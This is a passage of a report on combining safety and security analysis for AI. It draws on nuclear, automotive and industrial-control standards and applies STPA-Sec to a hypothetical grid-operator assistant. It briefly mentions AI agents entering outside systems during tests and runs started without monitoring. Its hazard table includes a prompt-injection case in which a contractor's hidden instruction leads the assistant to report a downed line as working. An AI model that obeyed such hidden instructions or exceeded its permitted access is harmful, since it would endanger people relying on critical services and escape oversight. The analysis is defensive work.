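The RubyGems allegations came from people outside OpenAI. Outsiders who test a system without permission may break computer crime laws or a company's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that the threat of account suspensions and lawsuits discourages good-faith research on AI. They asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts.

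Security researchers have somewhat better legal protection than safety researchers, which can affect who is willing to look for a problem. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, which it defines as work on security flaws or vulnerabilities. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives patients of one ethnic group worse advice may not fit that definition, because bias is not a vulnerability in the usual sense. The policy also does not prevent a company from suing.

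Protection for researchers should have conditions, or attackers could claim afterwards to have been doing research. Reasonable conditions would include taking no more data than the test requires, harming nobody, and telling the developer privately before publishing a dangerous method. The last condition comes from the security tradition and should not apply to findings such as bias, where publication does not help attackers and the people affected have a good reason to know.

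Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models, so both insiders and outsiders can report problems. The maker of the electricity-network assistant could use the company channel to report a flaw in the underlying model before it causes a blackout.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can protect people from attackers, but it also makes it harder for them to judge whether a company or an institute deserves their trust. ISED argues that nobody can trust or compare results without clear reporting. This is an argument, not a measured effect, and more openness will not always increase trust, because an institute that admits to a failure may look worse for a while than one that stays silent.

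Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, which discourages disclosure. Requiring all companies to report would reduce this disadvantage. In ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, Canada's government is now consulting on whether to act on AI incidents, among other transparency issues.

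Secrecy also reduces the expertise available to investigators. Arnold and Llerena note that academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies helped analyse the Hugging Face breach because the discussion was public. A regulator with a confidential file could have consulted far fewer people.

A company can often disclose that an incident happened without revealing how, which would avoid most of these harms and keep most of the security benefit of secrecy. For example, it could announce that its agents had entered an outside system, name the authority that has the details, and give a date for publishing them. The public would then know whom to question and when, and an attacker would learn little.

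## How other industries coordinate safety and security

Nuclear plant operators face the same choice between openness and secrecy. Their safety and security measures can also conflict physically, since a barrier that delays intruders may also delay firefighters. Carmakers and engineers of industrial control systems face similar conflicts, and all three industries have written rules for dealing with them.

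### Why nuclear power has two regimes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been responsible for writing nuclear safety standards since it was founded in 1957. According to *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by the agency's safety and security advisers, governments nonetheless regarded safety as a national matter until the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive material across borders. Governments adopted two safety conventions that year and two more in the 1990s.

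Nuclear security began with the fear that somebody would steal uranium or plutonium for a bomb. The first international guidance on preventing theft dates from 1972, and a convention took effect in 1987. Other radioactive sources got little attention, because most people assumed the radiation would deter thieves. That changed as terrorism increased. In 2005 governments adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism and extended the earlier convention to nuclear facilities.

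The IAEA still publishes its safety standards and security guidance in separate series. Five committees and a commission work on safety, and one committee works on security. An internal committee looks for places where safety and security affect each other. In 2009 a joint task force outlined a long-term plan to merge the series, but this had not happened by 2023. The advisers want a common drafting process. They also want a single glossary, because the agency's existing ones define some terms differently.

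Canada, Sweden, Britain and the United States each have one regulator for both safety and security, while Australia and France have two. A single regulator makes coordination easier, but it still depends on the police and intelligence agencies for much of its security work.

Governments and operators also divide the task of deciding what a plant must withstand. The operator works out the most serious accident the design must handle, and the regulator reviews the result. For attacks, the government defines a "design basis threat", which includes the attackers' numbers, weapons and possible help from insiders, because it has intelligence that the operator lacks. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, sets a minimum list of attackers and leaves AI developers to decide which others to expect.

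In the nuclear industry, safety engineers and security staff work together most closely when they choose what to guard. The engineers identify the equipment whose failure could release radioactive material, and security staff put extra barriers and access controls around it. Security staff could hardly choose the equipment alone, because they don't know which pumps and valves matter most.

### A door that must open and stay shut

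*The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by the IAEA's safety advisers, gives access during emergencies as a typical conflict between safety and security. Workers have to get out of the plant quickly and firefighters have to get in, but a door that lets them through may also let an attacker through.

The advisers recommend that safety and security specialists first look for a solution that serves both. For example, the door could open freely from the inside, stay locked from the outside and sound an alarm whenever someone uses it. Entry records can also help in an evacuation by showing whether everyone has left. If a conflict remains, the operator should choose the option with the lowest overall risk to the public.

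That rule is harder to apply than it looks, because safety engineers often have probabilities for accidents and security specialists rarely have them for attacks. A break-even calculation can help. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a locked door delays help during a fire and so causes a release of radioactive material. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an attack through the door that would cause a similar release, and *d* the share of such attacks that the lock would stop. The lock reduces overall risk if

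*d* × *a* > *p*

With invented figures of *p* = 1 in 100,000 and *d* = one half, the lock is worthwhile if *a* is above 1 in 50,000. Nobody can measure *a* accurately, but the operator can ask the government whether it is likely to be higher or lower than that.

The advisers also recommend joint exercises, a single chain of command for emergencies, and checking how every proposed change would affect both safety and security. For instance, maintenance staff who switch off the power in one area may also switch off its security cameras, and nobody may think to post a guard unless both departments see the plan.

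### Three standards for one car

Carmakers divide the work by cause. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian:

- A wire has broken. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers such faults.
- Every part works, but the camera system does not recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers performance limits like this, as well as foreseeable misuse by drivers.
- Somebody has sent the car a forged message. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

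ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard that covers hazards arising without a component failure, is probably the most useful precedent for language models. When an electricity network operator's AI assistant invents an outage record, no component has broken, so engineers who look only for faults will find nothing to repair.

The standards also rate dangers differently. Under ISO 26262, engineers consider how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could prevent it. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they consider the impact of an attack and how feasible it is.

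*When cyber threats become safety failures* (2026), from the engineering company Hitex, recommends shared interfaces between safety and security analyses. For example, if the security team finds that an outsider could forge a braking command, it can use the safety team's existing rating of brake failure. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) goes further by combining the car industry's hazard analysis with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of security threat. Engineers classify how probable each threat is, decide how many countermeasures it needs, and include its effects in the safety analysis.

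The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* describes a joint analysis of a research vehicle. The analysis found that attackers posed a credible threat to the machine-learning components if they could alter the inputs or outputs. It also identified other alarms and monitoring the vehicle could use. The team cautioned that a more mature vehicle might have given different results.

The car industry has not settled on one method for coordinating safety and security. The German carmakers' association has published a guide to choosing among at least ten kinds of risk analysis (VDA, 2025).

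### Industrial control and the "security environment"

Factories and power stations use IEC 61508 for functional safety and IEC 62443 for the security of control systems. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually called TR 63069, is a guide to using them together. It centres on a "security environment", which consists of all the countermeasures that protect the safety functions. Safety engineers assume that this environment works when they analyse risks. When safety and security conflict, the guide provides for a trade-off analysis. It places the safety and security assessments within a higher-level risk assessment.

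This division lets safety engineers do their work without becoming security experts. However, Ladkin (2019), in a message titled *IEC TR 63069* to a mailing list for safety engineers, identified the assumption as a key contention of the guide. In the same discussion, Thomas objected that defining a perfectly protected environment does not help anyone build one or prove they have it. StJohn-Green and Wetherill, in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, cite the first reported cyberattack on an industrial safety system, equipment meant to prevent accidents when other controls fail. If attackers can reach that equipment, the argument that the plant is safe no longer holds.

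Ladkin also objected that the guide ignored security measures that themselves reduce safety. For example, a strict password rule may keep intruders out of a control panel but also lock out an engineer during an emergency. The following year, in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, Ladkin (2020) called the guide's concept of a security environment "overly-strong" and its method of analysing security risks incomplete.

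The assumption is even harder to defend for language models. Nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection, so the network operator cannot promise its safety engineers that hidden instructions will never reach the assistant. The engineers have to plan for some attacks to succeed.

A further difficulty, according to a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), is that security changes constantly, while engineers tend to treat a safety analysis as static. A software update that closes a vulnerability may also change the system that the safety engineers assessed.

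### One bad recommendation, analysed step by step

Researchers at MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers that can arise even when every component works as designed. STPA-Sec extends it to attacks. Both methods treat an accident as a problem of control, in which a person or machine gives an instruction that is unsafe in the circumstances. This often happens because the person or machine has a wrong picture of the circumstances, which can arise by accident or because of an attack.

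Suppose the network operator's assistant recommends switching off line A for repair while line B, the only other line to a hospital, is already out of service. An analysis with STPA-Sec would go as follows:

1. **Losses.** The analysts list what the operator cannot accept, such as deaths, a loss of supply to the hospital, or a leak of confidential repair schedules.
2. **Hazards.** They identify conditions that could lead to those losses. Here the hazard is that no working line can supply the hospital.
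3. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who directs whom, and on what information. The assistant advises a planner, the planner instructs the control room, and the control room switches the lines. The assistant relies on contractors' requests, an outage database and sensors.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** They check four ways in which each instruction or recommendation could be unsafe. The assistant might approve the repair of line A when it should not, fail to recommend an urgent repair, recommend a repair too early or too late, or let one continue into the evening peak.
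5. **Causes.** They look for everything that could produce each unsafe action, whether accidental or hostile.

The table applies the last step to the approval of line A's repair. It shows what reviewers would probably find if they considered only their own subject, though good reviewers often look further.

| Possible cause | Safety-only review | Security-only review |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant overlooks the record of line B's outage | Finds it | Misses it, because there is no attacker |
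| The written procedure does not require a check of line B | Finds it | Misses it, because the assistant followed its owner's rules |
| A contractor's request contains a hidden instruction to report line B as working | Misses it | Finds it |
| Somebody deliberately delays the entry about line B | Finds the delay, but treats it as a rare accident | May treat it as minor, because nobody has stolen or altered data |
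| A security alarm cuts the assistant off from the database, so it uses yesterday's copy | Misses it by assuming that the database is available | Counts the cut-off as a success |

The last two causes are the best argument for analyzing safety and security together, because separate reviews could each be competent and still underrate or miss the danger. In the last case, the security measure itself causes the unsafe recommendation.

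The analysts can then write a rule that does not depend on the cause. The assistant may recommend switching off a line only after a separate program has confirmed the current state of the alternatives, using data that contractors cannot change. The program must be separate because a hidden instruction could make the language model ignore the rule. It should also use live measurements from line B, since a delayed entry would make the database look correct.

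Under this rule, forty requests could be stuck at once if the measurements fail during a storm. The operator therefore needs another way to confirm the state of a line, such as a phone call to the control room, and staff should practise using it.

### Does joint analysis find more hazards?

The evidence for analysing safety and security together is encouraging but limited. In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) applied three joint methods to a remotely operated model ship three metres long. The methods were FMVEA, which examines how each component could fail or be attacked; CHASSIS, which starts from how people use and misuse the system; and STPA with STPA-Sec.

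With FMVEA, the researchers mostly found problems with single components, such as a lost connection. STPA was better for finding dangerous interactions, such as a route that sends the ship to a dock while other ships are leaving. With CHASSIS, they found dangers in the order of operations, such as an operator starting work before completing the safety checks. The researchers concluded that STPA and CHASSIS can help analysts find more hazards than FMVEA, but the researchers did not publish a count of the hazards found. They applied the methods one after another, starting with FMVEA, so they may have found more hazards with the later methods partly because they knew the ship better by then.

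The more thorough methods can take longer. The hours listed in the study add up to 55 for FMVEA and 82 for STPA with STPA-Sec, not counting any separate work on countermeasures. Drawing the control structure alone took 30 hours.

STPA-Sec can also overlook a weakness that only leaks information, because it looks for causes of unsafe actions. In the network operator's case, the analysts might list the theft of repair schedules as a loss in step 1 and still miss unencrypted files, because those files never affect a recommendation.

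To fill this gap, *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) analysed the same ship again and added other security methods to STPA-Sec.

| Method added to STPA-Sec | Additional threats or vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagram, which maps where information travels | 5 |
| Misuse cases | 2 |
| Attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal into steps | 1 |
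| Business process diagram | 1 |
| Model of social interactions | 0 |

Most of the five threats involved missing encryption. When the researchers did the security analysis before the safety analysis, they also identified four more needs for secure communication, and failure to meet any of them could lead to an unsafe action. This finding supports looking at security early, but it comes from one team's second study of one ship, without a control group. The study also does not show how many of the new threats were serious.

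In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply STPA and two older methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found the methods about equally easy to use. STPA covered more kinds of safety requirement but took the students, who were beginners, longer to apply. The experiment compared only safety methods, so it does not show whether adding security helps.

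Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The tool's control structure includes the model, the software that checks the model's answers, a voting system, a final gate before results leave the tool, and the engineer on call. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) draws on STPA to study how agents can use tools safely. These applications show that engineers can describe an AI system in STPA's terms. To show that the method prevents accidents, researchers would need to compare systems developed with and without it.

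### Where the comparison with AI fails

A carmaker knows what brakes are for and can list the situations in which they might fail. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot complete even the first step of STPA for every use, because it does not know whether a customer will use the model to plan power cuts or write letters. The network operator can complete that step because its assistant has a specific job. A developer can also analyse its own laboratory, where it knows the purpose of each test and which systems an agent must not reach. For the tests behind the Hugging Face breach, the analysis could have included "start a run without monitoring" as an unsafe control action.

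AI models also change much faster than reactors or cars. If the network operator needed 82 hours for its analysis and repeated it in full for each monthly model update, it would spend almost 1,000 hours a year. It could probably reuse the losses, hazards and control structure, which took 42 of the 82 hours in the ship study. But it would have to recheck how the new model behaves, and a model that learns during use could change between checks. Torkildson and colleagues consider none of their three methods sufficient for such systems and call for continuous verification.

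Nuclear energy has an international inspectorate, the IAEA, and AI does not. The IAEA's legal right to inspect covers safeguards, which are checks on whether states have declared their nuclear material correctly and completely, but not safety or security. The agency reviews those only when a government asks, and national regulators carry out the compulsory inspections. The difference between the two fields is therefore narrower than calls for an "IAEA for AI" sometimes suggest.

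Nuclear safeguards would be difficult to replicate for AI. Inspectors can measure nuclear material and notice when some is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place.
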